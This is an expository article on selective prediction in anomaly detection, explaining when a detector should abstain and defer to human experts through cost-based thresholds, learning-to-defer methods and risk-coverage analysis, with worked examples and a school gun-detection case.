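# Selective Prediction for High-Risk Anomaly Detection: When a Detector Should Abstain and Defer to a Human Expert

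## Why an anomaly detector should sometimes decline to decide

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that do not fit the rest of a body of data, such as a fraudulent payment, a failing wind turbine or an intruder's logon. Most detectors label every input either "normal" or "anomalous". In selective prediction, the detector may instead abstain and leave the decision to a human expert. Many papers call this rejection, or a "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Interest revived as machine learning moved into hospitals, banks and vehicles, where a wrong output can do serious harm, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) points out.

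### One score and one threshold

There is no generally accepted definition of an anomaly. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) gives two well-known ones. Hawkins (1980) defined an anomaly as an observation so far from the others that it raises suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. Barnett and Lewis (1978) defined it as an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data. Under both definitions, anomalies are rare and different, but neither specifies how different an observation must be to count as an anomaly.

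An anomaly detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for more anomalous inputs. Some detectors fit a probability density f to past data and compute −log f(x), the surprisal of the input x, which is large when x is improbable under f. Others count how many training examples lie near the input.

The operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold. The detector labels an input anomalous if its score reaches the threshold and normal otherwise. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a simple method that sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean score. Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, describe another method, common when there are no labelled anomalies, that sets the threshold so that the share of flagged inputs equals the contamination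 factor, the expected proportion of anomalies in the data.

The detector can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is an anomaly that it labels normal, and the false negative rate is the share of anomalies that it misses. A false alarm, or false positive, is a normal input that it labels anomalous, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it labels anomalous.

If the scores of normal inputs and anomalies overlap, no threshold can avoid both false alarms and missed anomalies. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses infrared images of solar receivers, the tower-top panels in which molten salt absorbs concentrated sunlight. A cool surface is normal while the plant preheats but may signal a failure during power generation. A score that ignores the phase of operation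 gives both images the same value, so no threshold can separate them. In this case, an engineer can add the missing information. Often nobody knows what is missing, and then, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, more training data will not help because the available measurements do not determine the answer. More data will also not help if the model is too simple to represent the true boundary between normal inputs and anomalies.

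Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) gives the example of a severe disease, where a false positive is unpleasant for the patient but a false negative can ruin their health. In critical infrastructure, a false alarm wastes a technician's time, while a miss can lead to the loss of the service. But according to *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a stream of false alarms overloads staff and erodes their trust, until alarm fatigue leads them to ignore a genuine one.

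### The three-way rule

A detector that can abstain needs two thresholds, a lower one, L, and an upper one, U. Estievenart and colleagues state the rule this way, for an input x with anomaly score s(x):

- if s(x) ≤ L, label x normal;
- if s(x) ≥ U, label x anomalous;
- if L < s(x) < U, abstain.

The range between L and U is the abstention band. The abstention rate is the share of inputs on which the detector abstains, and coverage is the share it labels. Deferral means passing an abstained case to a human expert, who decides it. If L is minus infinity and U is plus infinity, the detector makes no errors because it labels nothing. If L equals U, the detector has a single threshold again.

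Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use the same rule with calibrated probabilities instead of raw scores. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 5% of the inputs assigned a probability of 0.05 turn out to be anomalies. Each input with probability p below the lower threshold therefore adds p to the expected number of misses, and each one at or above the upper threshold adds 1 − p to the expected number of false alarms. The inputs in between make up the review load.

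The same bookkeeping works for raw scores. Write F₀(t) for the share of normal inputs that score at or below t, F₁(t) for the same share among anomalies, and γ for the contamination factor. For continuous scores,

false negative rate = F₁(L)

false positive rate = 1 − F₀(U)

abstention rate = (1 − γ)[F₀(U) − F₀(L)] + γ[F₁(U) − F₁(L)]

Only the lower threshold, L, affects misses, and only the upper threshold, U, affects false alarms. A single threshold affects both, so moving it to reduce one error increases the other. With two thresholds, the operator can reduce both errors by sending more cases to an expert. How many to send depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how burdensome each review is, a trade-off that decision theory addresses.

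### A worked example

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 (1%) are anomalies. The scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of anomalies follow N(3,1).

A single threshold would naturally go at the midpoint, 1.5. About 6.68% of N(0,1) lies above it, and the same share of N(3,1) lies below. The detector therefore raises 0.0668 × 99,000 ≈ 6,614 false alarms and misses 0.0668 × 1,000 ≈ 67 anomalies. It catches the other 933, so only about one alarm in eight is genuine.

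Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. At a threshold near 2.67, the detector flags 1,000 inputs, in line with the contamination factor, but about 370 of those flags are false and about 370 anomalies go unflagged. The total number of errors is lowest at about 3.03, where the detector raises only 121 false alarms but misses 512 anomalies, more than half of them. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) describes the general problem that training on imbalanced data to minimise the overall probability of error leaves one of the two error rates high.

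If L is 1.0 and U is 2.33, the detector misses the 2.28% of anomalies that score below 1.0, or 23 anomalies. It raises false alarms on the 0.99% of normal inputs that score above 2.33, or 980 inputs. Compared with the threshold at 1.5, misses fall by two thirds and false alarms by 85%, but the detector abstains on about 14,960 inputs, 15% of the total, and 229 of them are anomalies.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Deferred | False positive rate | False negative rate | Error rate on labelled inputs |
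|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 1.5 | 6,614 | 67 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| One threshold near 2.67 | about 370 | about 370 | 0 | 0.4% | 37% | 0.7% |
| One threshold at 3.03 | 121 | 512 | 0 | 0.1% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Thresholds at 1.0 and 2.33 | 980 | 23 | 14,960 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Always "normal" | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |

Only one in 65 of the cases deferred to experts is an anomaly, or 1.5%, which is slightly more than the 1% in the raw data. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a deferred input is an anomaly ranges from 0.2% at the lower edge of the band to about 11% at the upper edge, so none of these cases is close to even odds. The whole system finds 977 of the 1,000 anomalies if the experts decide every deferred case correctly, as Muric and Minton assume in their formulas, but real reviewers make mistakes.

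### Why one error figure misleads

The usual measure of a detector that abstains is its selective risk, the average error on the inputs it labels. In the example this is (980 + 23) / 85,040, or about 1.2%. A rule that calls every input "normal" misses all 1,000 anomalies but has an error rate of 1.0%, so by this measure it does better than the detector with two thresholds, which misses only 23.

The formula for selective risk is sound. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) defends it as an estimate of "silent" failure, the chance that a prediction the system has accepted is wrong, which a patient with such a prediction might well want to know. But normal inputs make up 99% of the data here, so they dominate any average. Evaluations therefore need to report the false negative rate and the false positive rate separately, alongside the abstention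 rate. The rule that always predicts "normal" is then easy to spot, because its false negative rate is 100%.

The same thing happens with real data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes a model that classifies chemical compounds and abstains on the uncertain ones. It was right on 89.7% of the compounds it accepted. It accepted 84% of the compounds in the rarer class but was right on only 58.4% of those. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (2026) found the same weakness across 15 datasets in formal guarantees that hold only on average.

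Abstention also changes the proportion of anomalies among the inputs that the detector labels. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) examines an earlier observation that selective classifiers reject proportionally more of the rarer class. It measures the effect as the rare class's share of accepted inputs divided by its share of all inputs, a ratio that is 1 when there is no bias. In the worked example the ratio is 0.91, because the detector defers 23% of the anomalies and 15% of the normal inputs. The 23 misses are 2.3% of all anomalies but 3.0% of the 771 that the detector labelled, so a reader comparing two systems has to know which denominator each miss rate uses.

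The example also assumes that the operator knows both score distributions, which is never true. Operators instead estimate the error rates on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used to set the thresholds. These estimates carry over to later inputs if the calibration and future data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A distribution shift, a change between the data used to set up a detector and the data it later receives, can break that assumption. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, a random calibration set of 1,000 examples contains about ten anomalies, too few to estimate a false negative rate of 2% precisely.

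### Ambiguity and novelty

The abstention band is a form of ambiguity rejection, which means abstaining because an input lies close to the decision boundary. A detector can also abstain because an input is unlike the training data, which is called novelty rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, link these to two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguity comes from randomness in the event itself, which more knowledge cannot reduce, while novelty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. For novelty, they cite a medical model that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set.

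In ordinary classification, it makes sense to reject both ambiguous inputs and inputs unlike the training data. A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs loses nothing by rejecting a photograph of a lorry. But an input unlike the training data is often what an anomaly detector is meant to find. Perini and Davis observe that a novelty rejector would throw out every anomaly from outside the training distribution, "a full class", and they base their method on ambiguity alone.

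The worked example shows how much this objection matters. Suppose the detector treats every score above 1.0 as too novel to label. It then defers 15,707 normal inputs and 977 anomalies, a total of 16,684, and never labels anything anomalous. That is only about 1,730 more reviews than the band required, and it removes all 980 automatic false alarms. When anomalies are this rare, the extra reviewing is modest, and the main loss is speed, because every genuine alarm, however obvious, now waits for a person. If 20% of inputs were anomalies, the same change would nearly double the number of reviews, from about 16,500 to about 32,200.

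Novelty rejection still has one use. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors as one source of inputs unlike the training data. A high anomaly score does not show whether the machine or the sensor is failing, so an operator who wants to know needs a separate check or a person to look.

### From score to expert to recorded outcome

The detector computes a score and compares it with two thresholds. If the score falls outside the band between them, the detector applies a label, and an action may follow, such as a work order or a blocked account. If the score falls inside the band, the detector defers to an expert, who examines the input and any available context and then decides. Someone records the decision, and later the true outcome if it becomes known. The operator can use these records to retrain the detector or move the thresholds.

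A score above the upper threshold need not trigger every kind of action automatically. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) expects organisations to automate their response to well-understood threats identified with high confidence. But it calls for a person to approve anything that restricts access, since blocking a legitimate user from a critical application does real harm. *SNAD* (2026), which comes from a project that searches astronomical data for unusual objects, focuses mainly on the last step of the cycle, in which recorded decisions are fed back to the detector. The project's software refines the model after each round of expert feedback. An outlier that matters for one scientific task is irrelevant to another, and the detector can learn which outliers matter only from the expert's answers.

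The records have a gap, however, because experts see the deferred cases and usually the alarms, but nobody looks at what the detector labelled normal. In the worked example, the 23 misses are among some 83,300 such inputs, about one in 3,700, so a random audit of 1,000 would most likely find none. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, over one's own judgement, makes people even less likely to check these inputs unprompted.

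Gun detection in American schools provides an example of each kind of error. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches security-camera footage for firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts that meet a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff and then to school security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. No score summons the police automatically, so in effect the system has a lower threshold but no upper one. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts that reached the school district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews cautions that the rest were not all software errors, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

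On October 20, 2025, the software flagged a student at Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had reviewed and correctly cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer anyway, and at 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived. Police drew their guns on the student. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported in November 2025 that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the image and noticed the cancellation only afterwards.

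A lawsuit by four students alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If that probability were calibrated, nine in ten alerts with the same figure would show a gun. The inspector general's count makes this doubtful, but it can't settle the question because it covers alerts at every level of confidence.

The same software had missed a gun earlier, in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. District officials told Amanda Musa of CNN that he had been too far from the cameras, while the company's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible. Either way, the software raised no alarm, so the reviewers had no alert to check.

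## Where the abstention band should lie: the decision theory

### Chow's rule

The theory of abstention began with machines that read printed characters. Worn print and equipment noise corrupt some characters, so a machine that must name every character will make errors. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to determine when a machine should name a character and when it should reject it. He solved two forms of the problem, one that assigns a loss to each possible outcome and minimises the expected loss, and another that minimises the error rate for a fixed rejection rate.

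The simplest case has two labels, a cost of 1 for any error and a cost of c for abstaining. Let p be the calibrated probability that an input is an anomaly. A detector that picks the likelier label is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It should abstain when that probability exceeds c, which happens when

c < p < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule for two classes. If c is 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, the band vanishes, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value. With c at 0.2, an input gets the same label whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

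Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) gives the main consequence, which is that the slope of the curve on a plot of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, c. If an operator lowers c from 0.20 to 0.19, each newly rejected input had roughly a 20% chance of error, so five more rejections prevent one error. Near c = 0.02, preventing one error takes fifty more rejections. Under the optimal rule, each further rejection therefore tends to prevent fewer errors, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

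### Unequal costs

Chow's rule in this form treats misses and false alarms alike, which few operators of anomaly detectors would do. Let c_fn be the cost of a miss, c_fp the cost of a false alarm and c_r the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the expert is always right. For an input with probability p, the expected costs are:

- p × c_fn for labelling it normal;
- (1 − p) × c_fp for labelling it anomalous;
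- c_r for deferring it.

The detector should take the cheapest option. Labelling the input normal is cheaper than deferring when p × c_fn < c_r, and labelling it anomalous is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_fp < c_r. This gives the rule:

- label the input normal if p < c_r/c_fn;
- label it anomalous if p > 1 − c_r/c_fp;
- defer it if p lies between the two.

A band exists only if the first threshold is below the second, which requires

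c_r < (c_fn × c_fp) / (c_fn + c_fp)

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the same thresholds and condition, and credits the condition to Pietraszek. The right-hand side of the condition is the expected cost of guessing at p = c_fp/(c_fn + c_fp), the point where a detector without reviewers would switch labels because both have the same expected cost. Guessing has its highest expected cost at this point, so if a review costs more than that, no input is worth reviewing.

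Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2. Review is worthwhile at any cost below 1,000/110, or about 9.1, so there is an abstention band, which runs from an anomaly probability of 0.02 to 0.80. Without reviewers, the single threshold would be 0.09. The band extends much further above this threshold than below it because an unreviewed miss costs so much that the detector can label an input normal only when it is nearly certain.

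In the worked example of 100,000 inputs, p rises with the score, so p = 0.02 and p = 0.80 correspond to scores of 1.73 and 3.49. The table compares the band between these scores with the best single threshold and the earlier band from 1.0 to 2.33, assuming the experts are always right.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 2.26, no reviews | 231 | 1,166 | 0 | 34,800 |
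| Band from 1.73 to 3.49 | 103 | 24 | 4,660 | 19,800 |
| Band from 1.0 to 2.33 | 23 | 980 | 14,960 | 42,000 |

The earlier band catches far more anomalies, but at these costs it is worse than having no reviewers. Most of the inputs it defers have less than a 2% chance of being anomalies. It also raises 980 automatic false alarms at a cost of 10 each, when reviewing those inputs would have cost 2 each.

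The calculation also works backwards, from a proposed band to the costs it implies. If a review costs 2, the band from 1.0 to 2.33 is best for an operator who puts a miss at about 890 and a false alarm at about 2.2. Similarly, an operator who finds the 103 misses in the table unacceptable puts the cost of a miss above 100. Working backwards is useful because operators rarely know the costs in advance. Hu observes that error costs may be known from the application but that rejection costs are generally unknown. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the two kinds of cost may be in different physical units.

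The rule also requires accurate probabilities. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.01 to a group of inputs of which 5% are anomalies, the rule labels them normal at an expected cost of 5 each, when a review would have cost 2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and finds that separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off. An operator can also set the thresholds directly from labelled examples, allowing for the sample size.

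### An expert who makes mistakes

Suppose the expert misses a share e₁ of the anomalies and wrongly flags a share e₀ of the normal inputs. Deferring an input then costs

c_r + p × e₁ × c_fn + (1 − p) × e₀ × c_fp

Setting this equal to the cost of each automatic label gives the new thresholds:

lower threshold = (c_r + e₀ × c_fp) / ((1 − e₁) × c_fn + e₀ × c_fp)

upper threshold = ((1 − e₀) × c_fp − c_r) / ((1 − e₀) × c_fp + e₁ × c_fn)

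Hu's general rule, which lets the loss from rejecting an input depend on its true class, gives the same result. If e₀ and e₁ are zero, the formulas reduce to those for a perfect expert.

If the costs stay the same but the expert misses 10% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, the band's lower threshold rises from 0.02 to 2.5/90.5, or about 0.028, and its upper threshold falls from 0.80 to 7.5/19.5, or about 0.38.

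The upper threshold moves much further because the expert may dismiss a likely anomaly that is real, which is the mistake with the highest cost. At p = 0.8, flagging the input automatically risks only a false alarm, with an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Deferring it costs 2 for the review, 8 for the chance that the expert dismisses a real anomaly, and 0.1 for the chance that the expert flags a normal input. The total is 10.1, about five times the cost of the automatic alarm. At p = 0.02, the expert's mistakes add only 0.69 to the cost of the review. The expert's misses account for nearly all of the shift in the upper threshold. If the expert missed 10% of anomalies but never raised a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.40, whereas with a 5% false-alarm rate and no misses it would be 0.79.

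The condition for a band to exist also becomes stricter:

c_r < (1 − e₀ − e₁) × (c_fn × c_fp) / (c_fn + c_fp)

In the example, the highest review cost at which deferring is worthwhile falls from 9.1 to 7.7. If e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the expert flags normal inputs at the same rate as anomalies, and no input is worth deferring even if reviews are free.

In the worked example with this fallible expert, moving the thresholds changes the band considerably but lowers the total cost by only 7%, from about 27,800 to about 25,900. Few decisions change at the top of the band because only about 415 of the 100,000 inputs have probabilities between 0.38 and 0.80. The number of reviews falls more, from 4,660 to about 3,350.

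### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators have a fixed staff and no price for a review. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) study a detector that may abstain on at most a given share of its inputs. They prove that it makes the fewest errors by abstaining on the inputs with p closest to 0.5, so the band should widen evenly on both sides of 0.5 until it contains the allowed share. If a detector labelled an input with p = 0.45 and deferred one with p = 0.2, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors without changing the workload. Once the operator has a good estimate of p, unlabelled data are enough to set the width of the band, because the width depends only on how many inputs fall inside it.

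Muric and Minton derive the same rule from the value of a review. A perfect reviewer removes any error the detector would have made, so a review's value is the probability of that error, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This value peaks at p = 0.5 regardless of how the scores are distributed.

With unequal costs, the value of a review is instead the smaller of p × c_fn and (1 − p) × c_fp. If c_fn = 100 and c_fp = 10, this value peaks at p of about 0.09. The best use of a budget is to review every input for which the value exceeds a threshold v, chosen so that the queue is exactly full. The abstention band then runs from p = v/c_fn to p = 1 − v/c_fp, which is the earlier cost rule with v replacing the cost of a review.

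Suppose the experts in the worked example can review only 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs. Choosing those nearest 0.5 gives a band from 0.17 to 0.83 and leaves 327 errors, of which 309 are misses. Choosing by cost gives a band from 0.08 to 0.21 and leaves 676 errors, but only 215 are misses, so the total cost of errors falls from about 31,100 to 26,100. At the edge of this second band, v is about 7.9. One more review there would reduce the expected cost of errors by nearly four times the cost of the review, which gives the operator a good case for hiring more experts.

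Muric and Minton explain that the band also moves if the goal is a high F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, with recall, the share of anomalies that the system flags. F1 equals twice the number of anomalies found, divided by the sum of the number of inputs flagged and the number of anomalies. Flagging one more input that has probability p of being an anomaly adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only when p exceeds F1/2. The best single cut-off is therefore half the best F1 and never above 0.5. For the detector in the worked example, the best F1 is about 0.63 and the cut-off about 0.32.

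Reviews are most valuable around the same point. At the margin, F1 weights a miss against a false alarm in the ratio 2 − F1 to F1, about 2.2 to 1 in this example. An operator for whom a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm would therefore get the wrong band by maximising F1.

Muric and Minton also simulated the trade-off by drawing 10,000 probabilities at a time from three distributions, each with one peak near 0 and another near 1, and trying 900 pairs of thresholds. With equal peaks, the best F1 when reviewing 20% of inputs was about 0.93, and further reviews brought diminishing gains. Precision rose sharply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall climbed more gradually. When most probabilities were low, as they are in anomaly detection, the system needed substantially more review to reach a similar F1.

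These curves are a poor guide to how much review an anomaly detector needs. Even the simulation with mostly low probabilities has about 35% positives, compared with 1% in the worked example. The upper threshold never went below 0.50 in the simulations, so the search could not have found the band from 0.028 to 0.38 that suits the fallible expert above. Muric and Minton's formal objective also counts only the positives that the system finds, so an operator could maximise it by flagging everything and reviewing nothing. Their result about reviewing near 0.5 relies on the other objective they mention, the total number of correct decisions.

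They then applied the procedure to their company's software for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. The software reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. But they had no true labels for these pairs and calculated F1 from the software's own probabilities, so the result shows how much review a very confident classifier would need if its confidence were justified.

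### The risk–coverage curve

An operator who hasn't settled on a price or a budget can compare all the options on a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Each point corresponds to one level of strictness.

Franc and colleagues prove that three ways of choosing an operating point lead to the same kind of rule. The operator may set a penalty for abstaining, demand the lowest risk at a given coverage, or demand the highest coverage at a given risk. In each case, the detector should rank inputs by their expected loss if labelled, label those below a cut-off and abstain on the rest. The rules differ only in the cut-off and in how they treat inputs exactly on it, which may require a random choice. A score that ranks inputs correctly is therefore enough to trace the best risk–coverage curve, even if the score is not a probability. When false negatives and false positives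 carry different losses, c_fn and c_fp, the correct ranking is by the smaller of p × c_fn and (1 − p) × c_fp.

When the target applies to the average risk, the optimal rule accepts some inputs whose own risk is above the target, as long as safer ones balance them. In the worked example, the single threshold at 3.03 misses more than half of the anomalies but still keeps the error rate within 1%, so an operator who asks for the highest coverage with an error rate of at most 1% gets a detector that never abstains. Weighting the errors by cost avoids this problem.

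Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. Half of the coverage range in that average requires deferring more than half of the inputs, which few review teams could handle, so comparing detectors at a coverage the operator can staff is more informative.

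Abstaining more often lowers the risk only if the detector's confidence ranks the inputs correctly. Raising the confidence threshold from a to b discards the inputs with confidence between a and b. If the detector was more accurate on those inputs than on the ones that remain, average accuracy falls. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) calls such a range an "inversion zone" and states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no inversion zone exists. Doku describes the theorem as straightforward and uses it as a practical test, which sorts held-out data into confidence bands and checks whether accuracy rises from each band to the next.

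Doku trained a model of film ratings on early ratings from the MovieLens dataset and tested it on later ones, measuring confidence by how many ratings the model had seen for the user and the film. Abstaining on the least-supported 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than not abstaining. The count of past ratings showed where data were scarce but not where tastes had changed. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five copies of the model worked better. As the model abstained more, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, though it rose slightly at one point.

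On hospital records, accuracy never fell as coverage shrank. The task was to assign each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy was 35% on all the stays, 64% on the 23% with the highest confidence scores, and 99% on the top 0.9%. The confidence score ordered the cases well, but the 99% accuracy applied to only about 90 stays.

For an anomaly detector, the most dangerous inversion is at the bottom of the scale. If a new type of fraud resembles ordinary payments so closely that it gets the lowest scores, lowering the threshold L sends ordinary payments to the experts, while the detector still labels the fraud normal.

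### Learning to defer

All the rules so far use the same expert error rates for every input. Real experts are better at some cases than others, and cases that are hard for the detector may be easy for them. For example, a fraud analyst who can phone the customer can get information that the model lacks. In learning to defer, the system defers the cases on which the expert is likely to do better than the model, which need not be the cases on which the model is least certain. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with introducing this problem.

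Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. The classifier h(x) predicts a label, and the rejector r(x) is 1 if the system defers the input and 0 if it does not. If y is the true label and m the expert's decision, the system should minimise the expected value of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the classifier's errors on the inputs it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the rest. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the best classifier predicts the most probable label, and the best rejector defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of that label.

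This objective jumps between whole numbers of errors, so ordinary training methods, which follow gradual slopes, cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one. They give the model one more output than there are labels, with the extra output standing for "defer". For an anomaly detector the outputs are "normal", "anomalous" and "defer", and the model assigns them shares q that add up to 1. The loss on a training example is

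−log q(true label) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

so training always pushes up the share of the true label, and pushes up the share of "defer" only on examples that the expert got right. At the minimum, each label's share is proportional to its probability, and the share of "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the expert's chance of being right. Picking the largest share therefore reproduces the best rule. This property, that minimising the substitute also minimises the original objective, is called consistency.

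The basic objective counts all errors equally and treats reviews as free, and both assumptions matter for anomaly detection. With the earlier example of an expert who misses 10% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, at the same rates everywhere, it would defer every input with p between about 0.05 and 0.90. The costs of 100, 10 and 2 gave a band from 0.028 to 0.38. The basic objective would therefore keep some inputs that the expert should review and defer many likely anomalies that the detector should flag itself. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fee by writing the cost of deferral as α × [expert is wrong] + β, where β is the price of consulting the expert. Assigning different costs to misses and false alarms as well gives the cost of deferral derived earlier, with error rates e₀ and e₁ that now vary with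 the input.

Few operators have the data to estimate those rates, because the training set must contain both the expert's decision and the true label for each example. In 1,000 random inputs from the worked example, an expert who misses 10% of anomalies will miss about one, which is too few to learn which kinds of anomaly the expert overlooks.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that training a classifier together with its rejector can make the classifier more accurate, because training then takes account of which examples the system will reject. But a jointly trained system may need complete retraining for every new abstention rate. An operator who instead adds a rejector afterwards can keep an existing detector and change the rate by moving a threshold. Muric and Minton also cite a 2023 proof by Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best classifier and rejector together is NP-hard in general,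 even when both are linear, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Several experts, limited time and fatigue

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes the assumption of one expert who is always available and never changes. With several experts, the best rule is to choose the expert with the lowest expected cost, including any fee. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* looks for training losses that still find the right rule when the model can represent only a limited set of functions, a guarantee that several earlier losses lacked even with one expert. The standard approach to training needs every expert's answer on every example, but *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) concludes that a system can learn to defer well with substantially fewer answers.

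Experts also have limited time. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system learns during operation what each person or model is good at, and keeps each one's long-run workload within a limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies online learning when experts become overloaded. If deferred cases wait in a queue, each new one delays those behind it, so the review cost c_r rises with the length of the queue and the band should narrow at busy times.

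*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both which expert to ask and what extra information to buy for that expert. A fraud detector could request more details of a transaction, for example. The paper shows that the two choices can interfere with each other in training. If one expert's expected loss is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another's is 0.20 either way, the system should pick the first expert and buy nothing. But a natural training objective, which multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the information, picks the second expert, because it counts the 0.90 against the first even though the system would never choose that option. The paper's alternative learns how often each combination of expert and information fails when a reference expert succeeds, and how often it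 fails when the reference expert fails. This method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested on two datasets.

Experts also get tired, which can change where the best band lies. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false positive rate rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. Under the costs used above, for a reviewer who also misses 10% of anomalies, that change would narrow the best band from about 0.04–0.34 to 0.05–0.30. To account for such changes, Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on time and on the expert's recent record, so the system defers fewer cases when the expert's accuracy drops.

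The researchers tested the method on a standard set of small photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy over a session was modelled on that of three real annotators. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although there were too few data to confirm the smallest gain. On chest X-rays, the system's score for ranking positive cases above negative ones rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain with a real radiologist could be smaller.

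Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system observes the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

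## Guarantees from a labelled calibration set

The cost rule requires accurate probabilities, which few detectors produce. An operator with labelled examples can instead choose the highest false negative and false positive rates acceptable for the application, and set the thresholds from the examples' scores.

The obvious method, picking thresholds that just meet those limits on the calibration set, often fails on new inputs. Some calibration sets are easier than the inputs that follow, so the best-looking threshold may look good only by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this method with 200 calibration examples and a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted inputs. On new data, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

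Two methods account for chance variation in the calibration set. Conformal prediction finds each threshold by ranking scores, and Learn then Test runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold in a list.

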